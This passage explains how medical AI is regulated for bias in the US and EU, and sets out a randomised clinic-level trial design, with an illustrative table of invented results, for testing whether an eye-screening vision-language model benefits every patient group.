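Mehda and colleagues note that, at the time of a recent systematic review, the US FDA did not require bias evaluation for any medical AI device it had cleared. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommends that developers report performance for relevant patient groups, but FDA guidance is not binding.

A separate US rule from 2024 prohibits hospitals and other organizations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". By May 1, 2025, they also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty to identify tools may not cover a tool that receives only an image, even if the image reveals the patient's sex, but the general prohibition still applies to it.

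The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in products that need outside certification, which include many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. Mehda and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date for medical systems, which is unreliable for most medical devices.

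Voluntary standards cover some of what these laws leave out. STANDING Together, an international project, published recommendations in December 2024 for describing who is in a health dataset, who is missing and how the patient groups were recorded. CONSORT-AI lists what researchers should report about a clinical trial of an AI system. Neither standard defines how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

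### A trial that would test equity

A trial of equity would need to measure what happens to patients in each group with and without the model. Take a vision-language model that reads eye photographs at diabetes clinics and explains the result to staff and patients. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to three arms:

- Usual care, in which staff refer patients to an eye specialist.
- Photographs at the clinic, which specialists read remotely.
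- The same photographs, which the model reads.

Comparing the first and third arms would give the total effect of the new service. Comparing the second and third would separate the effect of the model from the effect of taking photographs at the clinic. ACCESS had no arm like the second, and Wolf and colleagues recommend that future studies include this comparison. Assigning whole clinics to arms would prevent doctors from applying what they learn from the model to patients in the usual-care arm.

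The researchers should choose the patient groups before the trial starts, including combinations such as Black women on Medicaid, and recruit enough people from each. The trial should include everyone due for an exam, not only those who agree to a photograph, because an access program most needs to reach people who rarely attend. Clinics should offer interpreters and record the language of each consultation, since the model's explanations may work less well in some languages.

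*Advancing Health Equity through Multi-Level Fairness in Health Informatics* (2026) lists access, quality of care, patient satisfaction and clinical outcomes as the traditional measures of health equity. The main outcome here could be the share of people with sight-threatening disease who start treatment within six months. The researchers would need to offer participants in every arm a full eye exam after six months to count missed cases fairly, with transport or home visits for those who had not attended. They should also report false alarms, unusable photographs, missed appointments and, after several years, vision loss.

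The most important result would be the absolute benefit for each group, which is its treatment rate with the model minus its treatment rate under usual care. The table gives three invented results for groups J and K.

| | Group J treated | Group K treated | Gap | Benefit for J | Benefit for K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 40% | 25% | 15 points | – | – |
| Model, first result | 60% | 50% | 10 points | +20 | +25 |
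| Model, second result | 65% | 40% | 25 points | +25 | +15 |
| Model, third result | 30% | 25% | 5 points | −10 | 0 |

The third result has the smallest gap but helps nobody. Group K is much better off under the second result than under usual care, even though the gap there is the largest. A hospital could reasonably adopt the model after the second result while finding out why group K gained less. If the model detected disease equally well in both groups but patients in group K could not get appointments, the hospital should spend its money on appointments, not on retraining the model.

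Relative measures can suggest a difference between groups when absolute measures show almost none, so researchers should specify the absolute measure in advance. In Goh and colleagues' experiment, scores rose by about 18 percentage points for both patients, but errors fell by about a third for the white man and nearly half for the Black woman.

Such a trial would need about 700 people with sight-threatening disease per group in each arm to detect a 10-point difference in benefit between two groups, and more because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. For smaller groups, researchers might need to combine results from several trials. They should keep the model and its prompt unchanged throughout a trial, or report results for each version separately, because an update could change the benefit for one group without changing the average.
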